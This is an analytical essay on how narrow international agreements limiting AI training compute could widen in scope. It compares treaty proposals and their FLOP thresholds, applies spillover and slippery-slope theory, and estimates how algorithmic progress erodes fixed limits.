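# Scope creep in narrow international agreements on AI

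## What a narrow AI agreement is and how its scope can widen

A narrow agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is an international agreement that regulates one defined activity and leaves related activities unregulated. In most proposals, that activity is training the largest AI models. The scope of an agreement is the set of activities, actors and purposes that its obligations cover, and it can grow after states have signed. A government considering a narrow agreement therefore has to judge both the limit as proposed and what it may later become.

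As far as the public record shows, no treaty limiting AI training is in force. There are only draft treaties, policy papers and scattered statements by governments and companies, most of them from 2023 or later.

### Training, inference and compute

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets these numbers. The developer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. A long first run (pre-training) gives the model its general abilities, and shorter later runs (post-training) refine it. Inference means running a trained model, for instance to answer a user's question.

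Training an AI model takes far more hardware than running it (inference). Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which most AI runs, to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Inspectors are much more likely to find a building that houses 100,000 chips than to find every small cluster that could hold a copy of the trained model, which is a large part of why drafters target training.

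Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. Drafters write the totals as powers of ten, so raising the exponent by one means ten times as much computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Barnett also works. It aims to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The paper illustrates the scale of training compute with Nvidia's H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP.

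The drafters want to limit danger, and they use compute as a proxy for it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what the trained system can do. But nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training, and they think it may be too late to act afterward. A developer can count the training operations in advance. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that outsiders can verify the count and that it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks.

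The correlation is loose, though, and Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and argue that it should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. A treaty that bans every training run above a compute threshold uses it to determine exactly that. Drafters accept this crude measure because the alternative is to guess at capability. But it leaves a standing reason to extend the rule whenever danger turns up below the threshold or outside training altogether, since the treaty's purpose then covers cases that its text does not.

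Some companies now favour limits based on capability instead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes limits that change over time and are based on perplexity (a score for how well a model predicts text) and other evaluations. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants national law to tie safety standards to capability levels, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A capability limit would not become obsolete just because training became more efficient, but assessors can measure capability only once a model is at least partly trained.

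### How far apart the proposals stand

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four deal mainly with verification and leave the compute thresholds open. The other four are the MIRI draft, a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). Each sets a strict threshold, the amount of training compute above which the agreement forbids a run. Three of the four also set a lower, monitored threshold, above which a developer must report the run or get permission for it.

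The last column of the table is calculated from the H100's rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second. Chips run below their rated speed in practice, so a developer would need more of them than the column shows.

| Proposal | Forbidden above (FLOP) | Monitored or licensed above (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the ban in 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | about 120 |
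| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | no figure | about 1,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 120,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 120,000 |

The highest ban starts at a thousand times the compute of the lowest. A ban at 10^24 would prohibit training runs of a size that developers have already completed many times. Scher and colleagues put the number of models above that line at between 50 and 100 by mid-2025, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10^24. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. So two agreements could both limit "only the largest training runs" and still affect very different sets of developers on the first day.

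Thresholds in earlier proposals varied just as much. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. These can't be compared directly with those in the table, because the proposals set different rules for what happens above the threshold. Tolga Bilge's proposal, for example, would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all training above 2.5×10^25 FLOP. The thresholds vary because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, as Scher and colleagues admit. The first threshold in a real treaty would therefore be a negotiated guess, and the parties should expect somebody to ask for a revision.

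### Five ways in which scope can widen

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more actors without any change to the text. A university laboratory that cannot afford a 10^24 run when the agreement is signed may be able to afford one some years later, and the ban then binds it in practice. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that, as hardware improves, the same quantity of compute fits into smaller facilities. More actors can then break the rule, and inspectors have more places to watch. The threshold may also prevent less of what it was meant to stop, because models would keep improving under a compute cap as data and algorithms get better, as Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

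Parties can also lower the threshold. If a ban starts at 10^24 and researchers find a way to get the same capability from a tenth of the compute, the parties might respond by moving the threshold to 10^23. Barnett treats such a step as a requirement of any regime of this kind, since published estimates of the yearly drop in compute needed for a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold. Parties can raise the threshold too, and Finke proposes an agreement whose limit rises in steps once the parties' conditions for safe development are met.

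The scope widens more when parties add activities, because a treaty on training might then cover a company that only runs other people's models. Barnett describes several ways one restriction could lead to another. If someone trains a dangerous model, governments can't verify that every copy is gone, so they have to monitor inference. If algorithms keep improving, governments have to restrict research. If developers learn to spread one training run over many small clusters, governments that began by regulating only the largest data centres might lower the permitted cluster size or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

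The MIRI draft includes much of this from the start. It requires parties to place any cluster above 16 H100s in a monitored facility, track chip production and restrict some AI research. Scher and colleagues say the research limits may eventually expand to cover more approaches to AI. The draft is hardly a narrow agreement by the definition above. Scher and colleagues started with a limit on training, asked what would defeat it, and added provisions to prevent that, so the draft is a useful record of where they think a narrow agreement would come under pressure to widen.

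An agreement can take on new purposes without any change to a number or a list. States might cap training because they fear losing control of AI, then keep the cap to protect jobs. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders may want progress on unemployment and concentration of power before they lift the restrictions. Finke warns that signatories could agree on a limit but disagree about whether it is meant to address runaway AI, military AI, engineered pandemics or unemployment, and would then disagree about when it should end. People already give different reasons for a slowdown. The blogger josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, describes acquaintances who know little about AI safety but support a slowdown because of labour displacement, and lists electricity use and inequality among the other reasons people give. Policing speech could also become a purpose.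 The MIRI draft gives inspectors supervised access to all the data behind a monitored run, and a government could try to use that access to search for unwelcome opinions instead of dangerous methods, though none of these texts proposes this.

The fifth route is copying, as when a trade agreement uses a treaty's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to decide who may buy chips. A partial example is the use of thresholds in domestic measures, which Scholefield and colleagues regard as a precedent for the treaty proposals. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models with "systemic risk", and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP. The treaty proposals they reviewed adopted such thresholds and generally set them lower. Copying can therefore make a type of rule stricter as it spreads, although in this case it has spread only from law into proposals.

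### Consent, and the difference between pressure and widening

Scope creep here means widening an agreement beyond what a party accepted when it joined, without that party's new and freely given consent. An agreed extension binds only the parties that separately accept it. For example, if thirty states cap training and twenty of them later sign a protocol on inference, the other ten have the same obligations as before. It would be scope creep if a treaty body lowered the training threshold for all thirty states over the objection of a few.

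It is sometimes unclear whether a state has consented to a wider scope. A state may accept in advance a procedure for changing the thresholds, as most parties to the MIRI draft would, and then dislike the result. It may also agree to a wider rule because refusing would have serious consequences. The MIRI draft, for example, denies non-parties access to AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Such consent may not be entirely free. Consent is also unclear when cheaper computing lets more organizations reach a fixed threshold. A state that agreed to a threshold of 10^24 did consent to it, but may have expected it to cover a handful of companies and not its universities.

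Pressure to widen an agreement does not always widen it. Barnett's chains show that a training limit may stop working unless governments extend it, but not that governments would do so. A government could instead tolerate the weakened limit, let the agreement lapse or withdraw. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can mostly detect facilities of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. An agreement that has to cover ever smaller clusters could therefore break down before its scope has grown very far.

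### Three positions on widening

Some advocates want a narrow agreement to grow. MIRI outlines a path in which the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips at home. They then open channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. Verifiable limits on training come later, and other countries join after that. Scher and colleagues defend the staged approach because arms control has historically developed this way and because it lets governments act before they have the will for a full agreement. If each stage needs a new signature, this is agreed widening, and its proponents are open about where they hope it leads.

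Others see the same path as a danger to liberty, innovation or national sovereignty. Barnett presents it as an advantage that slowing or steering AI development requires largely the same apparatus as halting it. Someone who would accept a slowdown but not a halt could treat that overlap as a reason not to build the apparatus. Scher and colleagues grant that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. They reply that a private race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, and that narrow mandates and multilateral control would reduce the risk of abuse. This reply is persuasive only to readers who think superintelligence is near.

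The objection from innovation has the support of Donald Trump, who has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported in November 2026, though he also said that it needs watching. Sovereignty is partly a practical matter. Finke argues that a state may quickly change its view of AI and so will want a plausible way out, and that an agreement that leaves it too little room invites violation.

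The third position is that an agreement limited to AI training omits too much. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the labour market, the environment and global inequality matter, but exclude them from their review because the proposals they discuss do not directly apply to these issues. A country with no company anywhere near 10^24 FLOP may care more about lost jobs, or its share of the gains from AI, than about a threshold that none of its firms will reach for years. On this view, a narrow agreement would use scarce diplomatic effort on the fears of the leading AI powers. If its scope did widen, it might extend to smaller computers and more research but never to wages or access.

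## Theory: why a first commitment might lead to further ones

Barnett's chains of restrictions don't explain why governments would agree to extend a limit on training. Political scientists, economists and lawyers have offered explanations since the 1950s, but in work on coal, gun registers and poison gas, not AI. Their arguments need adjusting for a treaty, because a treaty normally binds only the states that accept it, whereas a majority of voters can bind everybody in a country.

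### Spillover from one sector to the next

In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), the political scientist Ernst Haas studied the European Coal and Steel Community, which six governments set up after a French proposal in 1950. He used the term "spillover" for the pattern he found, in which cooperation in one area creates needs or interests that lead governments to cooperate in others. For instance, a common market in coal works badly if every country sets its own freight rates, so governments that share a coal market have a reason to coordinate their railways too.

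Haas attached two conditions, according to Hart's short biography *Haas, Ernst B*. Governments must see that extending the arrangement would increase its benefits, and they must stand to lose more by going back on the original bargain than they would gain by recovering their sovereignty.

A training limit easily meets the condition about benefits. If developers can get a forbidden capability from a smaller run, every party can see that a wider rule would protect the benefits of the first. The condition about losses from going back is harder to meet. Members of a common market lose customers and suppliers when they leave. A state that leaves an agreement that only limits training loses mostly the other parties' restraint, and it regains the freedom to build what may be the most valuable technology of its time. It would lose more if membership also brought something it used every day, such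 as access to chips. The MIRI draft would withhold chips from non-parties, which would make the agreement last and, for the same reason, make spillover more likely.

Somebody also has to push for further commitments. Niemann and Schmitter (2009) explain that Haas's school, the neofunctionalists, gave much of the credit for this to organised interests and to supranational institutions acting independently, and paid more attention to the attitudes of elites than to popular support. An AI treaty would have inspectors and a secretariat, who would know better than anyone where the limit was failing and whose jobs would depend on the work continuing. A developer that has to stop at 10^24 FLOP has good reason to resist a lower limit, and equally good reason to demand that the rule cover rivals who get the same result by other means. Niemann and Schmitter add that Jean Monnet, the French official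 behind the coal and steel plan, recognised spillover before scholars named it. A planner can therefore start narrow on purpose, much as MIRI's staged path does.

In Hart's account, Haas allowed that politics could push integration "forward, backward, and around" as governments and interest groups redefined what they wanted. Haas (1961), in *International Integration*, was already asking whether methods developed in Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels would work in Accra, Bangkok or Cairo. By 1975 he had concluded that applying the Western European pattern to regional schemes in the Third World had been a mistake. By then European integration had also fallen short of what the theory predicted, and interest in the theory revived only when integration picked up again in the mid-1980s. Rosamond, in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, argues that later readers have treated the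 theory as more static than Haas did. But it still grew out of a region where parties, bureaucracies and interest groups worked across borders. The United States and China share few such bodies, so an AI agreement between them seems at least as likely to stall or shrink as to grow.

### Chip registers and the falling cost of the next step

Haas wrote about governments that mostly wanted to go further. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh takes the point of view of someone who does not. He defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision that a person might like materially raises the chance that other people will later make a decision that the person opposes. Because other people make the later decision, a voter who sees the difference between registering guns and confiscating them can still worry that later voters will choose confiscation.

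A first step can lead to a second by making it cheaper. Volokh gives the example of police cameras on street lamps. Suppose that 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras whose tapes the police quickly erase, and 60% want cameras with permanent archives and face recognition, but that 30% of each pro-camera group oppose buying the equipment because of its cost. A proposal for full surveillance gets 42% of the vote and fails. The modest version gets 56% (14 plus 42) and passes. Once the cameras are up, nobody can object to the cost of buying them, so a proposal to add archives and face recognition gets 60%. No voter has changed their mind about surveillance, but the moderates have helped bring about the outcome they liked least.

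Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal power a measure would give a government, and what else these would make easier. The table applies his questions to a training limit.

| What the government gains | What it sets up to enforce a training limit | What becomes cheaper afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | A register of who owns AI chips and where they are | A lower threshold, or a tax on computing |
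| Tools | Meters and cameras in data centres | Monitoring of inference |
| Experience | Inspectors who can tell one kind of computation from another | Rules for particular uses of AI |
| Legal power | A right to enter declared sites | Searches for other purposes |

A first agreement lowers the cost of some further commitments more than others. Inspectors who check that nobody in a data centre is training a model have to be able to tell training from inference, so they will already be monitoring inference, and regulating it would take little new equipment. A register of chips is much less help to a government that wants to restrict research, since work on a new algorithm can begin without any chips, and it is no help in compensating people who lose their jobs. If lower costs drive scope creep, an agreement should therefore expand to smaller clusters and inference well before it covers research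 or compensation for job losses.

Such reuse has happened with other registers. Volokh cites the legal scholar Peter Swire on American Social Security numbers. The government introduced them with an assurance that they would not become national identity numbers, but once it had paid for the system, it was tempted to use them for other things. Volokh's remedy in the camera case is to buy equipment that cannot support face recognition. The equivalent for AI would be a device that reports only whether a run has passed the threshold and keeps no other record.

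Other states cannot vote to widen a treaty party's duties unless it has agreed to be bound by such votes. But its own legislature can put a chip register to a new use without amending the treaty. For citizens and companies, then, much of the danger from easy next steps comes from their own state.

### Leaky rules

A weakly enforced rule can also create demand for a stricter one. Volokh imagines an electorate in which any change needs 55% of the vote. Only 50% prefer a strictly enforced ban on marijuana to legal marijuana, so a strict ban fails. A leniently enforced ban gets 60% and passes. Once it is in place, 60% vote to enforce it strictly. They include a fifth of the electorate who would rather have kept marijuana legal, but who would also rather see a ban strictly enforced than openly flouted. Only 50% would then vote to make marijuana legal again, so the strict ban stays.

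This mechanism fits a training limit better than any of Volokh's others. A government could easily rank no limit first, a well-enforced limit second and a poorly enforced limit last, because poor enforcement holds back those who comply and rewards those who cheat. Once in the agreement, such a government would press for tougher inspections and smaller permitted clusters. The analogy breaks down at the last step, though, because Volokh's voters need a supermajority to restore legal marijuana, whereas a state that may withdraw can return to having no limit by itself. Poor enforcement could therefore destroy the agreement as easily as expand it, depending largely on what states would lose by leaving.

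### Changed minds and political momentum

In some of the slippery slopes Volokh describes, people change their minds. Someone with no time to study a drug may reasonably treat the law against it as evidence that the drug is dangerous. Volokh cites a survey by Paul Sniderman and Thomas Piazza in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when interviewers told people that Congress had enacted them. He conjectures that the effect is strongest on complicated subjects, among people without firm views, and where the public trusts the institution that made the law.

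Training compute is complicated, and few voters have a view about 10^24 FLOP. If governments forbid training runs above that size, many people will conclude that larger runs are dangerous, and some will ask why a run half that size is safe. It is less clear that the public would trust such a law. Volokh expects little effect from laws that the public regards as favours to special interests, and a limit on new training could look like a favour to companies that have already trained their largest models.

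One political victory can create momentum for the next, because legislators seldom know how strong a movement is and guess from whether it won last time. A treaty on AI training would make the groups that campaigned for it look powerful, and one such group, MIRI, has published the further measures it would like. Volokh thinks people who oppose a movement's later goals can rationally oppose even a modest first proposal because of who is behind it. A measure that most people think is good may then fail because enough of them fear what would follow, which he calls the slippery slope inefficiency.

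A sponsor's promise to go no further offers little protection. In *Slippery Slope Arguments*, Volokh cites a vice chairwoman of the Princeton Regional Health Commission who in 1993 denied any slippery slope toward a total ban on smoking in public places. She said the commission was concerned about minors' access to cigarette machines. It later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. Volokh has more confidence in legal barriers to the feared next step, and in packages that give each side something, so that neither looks like the winner. Winning can also weaken a movement. Donations to American anti-alcohol groups fell sharply once Prohibition was in force.

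### Why 10^24 is a weak stopping place

These slopes would matter less if there were an obvious place to stop. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between enemies, asked why some limits hold in war although no court enforces them. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes his *Arms and Influence*, where he observes that the armies of the Second World War did not use gas and that the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea. "No gas" is a simple rule, while "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. He asks of a limit of ten nuclear weapons, "Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" Adversaries who cannot negotiate the details need conspicuous stopping places, such as a river, a national border or complete abstention.

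A limit of 10^24 FLOP has the same weakness as a limit of ten weapons. A training run slightly above the limit is the same activity, on the same machines, as one slightly below it. If another delegate proposes a limit half or twice as high, a delegate defending 10^24 cannot point to any difference in kind, so the limit can move in either direction.

A limit of "no training" would be conspicuous, but governments could hardly accept it, since banks, hospitals and universities train small models all the time. "No run larger than any so far" might work better, because anyone could look up the size of the largest run if developers disclosed their runs honestly. But it would be far too permissive for drafters who want the limit well below the largest existing models.

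Schelling allows that an arbitrary number can sometimes serve as a limit. Lines of latitude mean nothing on the ground, he notes, but they are on everybody's map, so negotiators who need a line can use one. The 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act has a little of this advantage over a figure that nobody has used before. Limits can also become harder to break over time. In his 2005 Nobel lecture (*Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*), he recalls President Eisenhower saying in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet, but nobody acted on the remark. Schelling says tacit conventions are sometimes harder to destroy than written ones because they exist in people's minds and not on paper.

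He was mostly describing bargains that enemies reach without talking. He grants that negotiators with enough time and lawyers could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. Treaty drafters have both, so they can set an arbitrary number and a procedure for changing it. The arbitrariness would become a problem later, if one party exceeded the number by 5% and the others had to decide whether that mattered.

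Drafters could make the threshold less crude by adding conditions, but complicated rules are also unstable, because they are hard to administer. In *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, Volokh notes that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test was so hard to apply. Inspectors who had to work out which post-training runs count toward a total might similarly ask for a simpler rule, such as a much lower threshold or none.

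### Harder bargaining over the first text

Governments that expect an agreement to last will bargain harder over its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides the problem into two phases. States first bargain over several possible deals, all of which they prefer to no deal but rank differently. They then have to enforce the deal they chose. Fearon models enforcement as a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat than if both comply. Earlier theorists had argued that cooperation is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a cheat then has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon accepts this for enforcement but adds that a longer future also makes it more worthwhile to hold out for better terms.

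To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state's preferred version of a deal is worth 6 a year to it, any other version is worth 5, and the state can get its preferred version by refusing to sign for one year. If the agreement will end three years from now, signing today is worth 15 in total and holding out is worth 12. If it will end twenty years from now, signing today is worth 100 and holding out is worth 114.

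Fearon's argument concerns the terms of a deal, but the prospect that the deal will later grow raises the stakes in the same way. The definition of "training" is a detail in a five-year agreement that affects a few dozen companies, but governments might argue over it for years if the text could one day cover most computing. Fear of scope creep may therefore slow negotiations, even among governments that would like a narrow agreement. Advocates who call the agreement a first step make this worse. An expiry date would lower the stakes, but it would also weaken the deterrent to cheating, because governments would have less future cooperation to lose.

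### A worked example of joining

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A narrow agreement brings a state a benefit of 10. The state would lose 60 from an unwanted widening and 25 from leaving. Staying out is worth 0.

If the state cannot leave, joining is worth 10 minus 60 times the chance of widening, so it should join only if that chance is below 1/6. If the state can leave, it will do so if the agreement widens, because it would lose 25 by leaving and 60 by staying. Joining is then worth 10 minus 25 times the chance of widening, so the state should join if that chance is below 2/5. If the state can veto any widening, there is no such risk, and joining is worth 10 whatever the other parties want.

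| Chance of unwanted widening | Value of joining, no exit | Value of joining, with exit | Value of joining, with veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | -8 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | -20 | -2.5 | 10 |

The right to leave is worth less the more a state loses by using it. If the state lost 60 or more by leaving, the right would be worth nothing here. If it lost less than 10, it should join however likely the widening was. Drafters who punish withdrawal to hold an agreement together therefore deter cautious states from joining, unless they also penalize staying out. If the state lost 15 by staying out, it would join even without a right to leave, as long as the chance of widening was no more than 25/60, or about 0.42, though it would be just as worried about widening as before.

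The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. An ally that guarantees a state's security, or a supplier of its chips, may press the state not to use its veto, so having a veto does not rule out an unwanted widening. Leaving the agreement may damage a state's reputation and make its next agreement harder to get, and this harm is difficult to estimate in advance. A state may also gain from widening if the new rule mainly restrains its rivals. In that case it should be wary of giving every party a veto, since one other party could block the extension it wants or a repair that the original limit needs to keep working.

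### Whether the argument proves too much

Any agreement could be a first step toward further commitments. Volokh acknowledges that societies accept police departments, even though one could in principle be the first step toward a police state. Critics of slippery slope arguments say that anyone who takes them seriously must reject all government power. By the same reasoning, a state that rejected a limit on AI training because the limit might expand would also have to reject arms control, trade agreements and postal conventions.

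The objection defeats a slippery-slope argument that names no mechanism, but it has less force against one that names a mechanism and explains why it would operate in the case at hand. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, claim only that one step makes another more likely, which need not mean very likely. A critic of a training limit who says only that "this will lead to total control of computing" has given no reason to believe it. Saying that inspectors will already be watching inference would supply a reason, and the drafters could respond by changing what the inspectors see. Refusing the first step also carries risks. Volokh notes that blocking a modest measure can provoke the public into demanding a drastic one, and a serious AI accident in a world without any limits could provoke the same demand.

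Volokh also quotes the philosopher Wibren van der Burg, who argues that people who can stop now will be able to stop later. Volokh replies that the majority may still be able to stop but no longer want to. Van der Burg's point is stronger for treaties than for national laws, because a state with a veto can stop later. But a different government may hold the veto by then. If it freely accepts a wider agreement, that is agreed widening and not scope creep, but this distinction will do little to reassure people who supported the narrow agreement because they trusted the old government to refuse a wider one.

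None of this reasoning gives the probability that an agreement will widen, which the worked example depends on. Volokh reports that confiscation followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia, but says nobody can be sure that registration helped cause it. He left detailed case studies out of his article because it is hard to tell whether a later law would have passed without the earlier one, but he suggests that researchers study cases where a slippery slope seemed likely and did not happen.

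## Measurements: does a fixed compute limit keep covering the same systems?

A fixed limit on training compute doesn't keep covering the same systems, because the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares two Chinese models released about seven and a half months apart, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer model performs better, though it took roughly 8×10^23 FLOP to train, about a tenth as much as the older one. Part of its lead comes from reasoning at length before it answers, but even versions of the two models without that ability performed about equally. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would cover the older model but not the newer, better one.

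### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers state algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. At 3x a year, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take a third of that next year and a ninth the year after. Algorithmic progress in this sense usually includes better training data as well as better algorithms.

The figure of about 3x comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023. The paper uses a known formula for a model's prediction error, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and E is the error that remains however large both become. It lets each parameter and each piece of data count for more each year, and estimates how much more by fitting the formula to past models. The estimate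 covers pre-training only. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4x and a study of falling prices for open models that found about 3x after allowing for cheaper hardware.

A later estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), is about twice as high. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, often become too easy within months, so few can measure progress over a long period. The paper therefore combines 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Each model has a capability C on this scale and each benchmark has a difficulty, and a model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability.

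They then related capability to training compute F with the equation C = k log F + b, where k is the gain from more compute and b reflects the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. Across three families of Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

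That estimate is very uncertain, because k depends on only twelve models. The first two Llama families imply yearly factors of about 5x and 4x, while Llama 3.1 implies 20x, for reasons that Ho and colleagues can't explain. Their full range is 1x to 50x. A factor of 1x would mean no progress, so a threshold would never have to move.

MIRI used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each score level on a composite index of ten benchmarks, it found the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far and drew a line through them, whose slope gives the yearly fall in compute. The median fall across the levels was 16x, and a weighted average was close to 60x. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2x to about 30,000x, which led one critic to call the method unreliable. The critic also suspected that two unusually inefficient models had skewed the result. Dropping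 both lowered the average to 44x and left the median at 16x, and the critic withdrew the objection about those models but still considered the method unreliable. Developers may also have trained newer models to do well on these benchmarks. After weighing other evidence, MIRI's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

Both sides of the argument made forecasts. The model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP and scored just under 66 on the index in September 2025. MIRI predicted that a year later somebody would reach 65 with about 1.9×10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The critic predicted 3×10^23, about a thirteenth. So even the critic, who distrusted the method, expected the compute needed to fall much faster than 3x a year, at least on this index. The forecasts are awkward to check, however, because the index changes its tests over time.

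Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published figures and finds error bars from 1.1x to 300x a year. Much of the uncertainty arises because many developers don't disclose their training compute. Some estimates also assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which Parker Whitfill has argued could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Epoch AI's best guess, with post-training included, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

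These studies partly measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up, or how quickly developers can match an existing capability with less compute. Other researchers study how much the most advanced models gain from better methods. Catch-up matters more for a treaty threshold, because the parties will want to know how soon a permitted training run will produce a capability that now requires a forbidden one. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, matters for the same reason if the treaty leaves existing models in use. MIRI counts distilled models and Ho and colleagues leave them out of their main estimate, so MIRI's number is closer to what a treaty drafter needs, though noisier. Epoch AI's 10x seems a reasonable figure to plan with, and 3x looks too low now that post-training contributes so much.

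### How fast would a limit of 10^24 FLOP have to fall?

Suppose the parties want to keep forbidding whatever capability takes 10^24 FLOP on the day they sign. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of r each year, the threshold has to fall a hundredfold, to 10^22 FLOP, in log(100)/log(r) years.

The fall in the compute needed matters sooner for the clusters of up to 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, which it describes as unprecedentedly long and perhaps detectable. That assumes the chips run at their full rated speed. At half that speed, which is more realistic, they would need four years, and would perform about 2.5×10^23 FLOP in one year. One year on an unmonitored cluster is therefore enough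 to train a system that once needed 10^24 FLOP, once the compute needed has fallen fourfold.

The table shows both results. The last column shows how soon the cluster limit would fall to a single chip if the parties lowered it in step with the threshold. Scher and colleagues think the parties would have to do this to verify the same capability.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold falls from 10^24 to 10^22 in | One year on 16 H100s is enough after | Cluster limit falls from 16 H100s to one in |
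| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3x | 4.2 years | 15 months | 2.5 years |
| 6x | 2.6 years | 9 months | 1.5 years |
| 10x | 2.0 years | 7 months | 1.2 years |
| 16x | 1.7 years | 6 months | 1.0 year |
| 60x | 1.1 years | 4 months | 0.7 years |

Even at the slowest rate here, the parties would face a request to change the numbers within about a year. The request would come sooner if clusters were linked, because four clusters of 16 H100s that could train one model between them would reach 10^24 FLOP in a year without any algorithmic progress. Barnett suggests that a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to prevent this.

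The calculation assumes that capabilities become dangerous right at the threshold. MIRI set its threshold lower to leave a buffer. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. A ban at 10^24 then leaves a thousandfold margin, which lasts 6.3 years at 3x a year, 3.9 years at 6x and 2.5 years at 16x. A ban at 10^27, like the ones that Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre propose, leaves no margin, and the parties would have to start lowering it immediately. The ban that looks narrowest at signing could therefore come under the most pressure to widen. A government that mainly fears scope creep may do better with a low threshold that can stay fixed for some years, although that rule would be much stricter from the start.

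Delay also reduces the margin. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect in one or two years. Suppose negotiators write 10^24 FLOP into a draft and ratification takes two years. If training efficiency improves 3x a year, the treaty will initially permit systems that would have taken 9×10^24 FLOP to train at the time of drafting. At 16x a year, it will permit systems that would have taken 2.6×10^26 FLOP. Fearon's argument predicts long bargaining over a text that might later grow. Such delay would make that growth more necessary.

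### Would a cap slow algorithmic progress?

All these rates come from years when developers were free to train ever larger models. A ban would remove some of the causes. For example, nobody could build a new, more capable model for others to distil, so catch-up might slow once developers had learned what they could from existing models.

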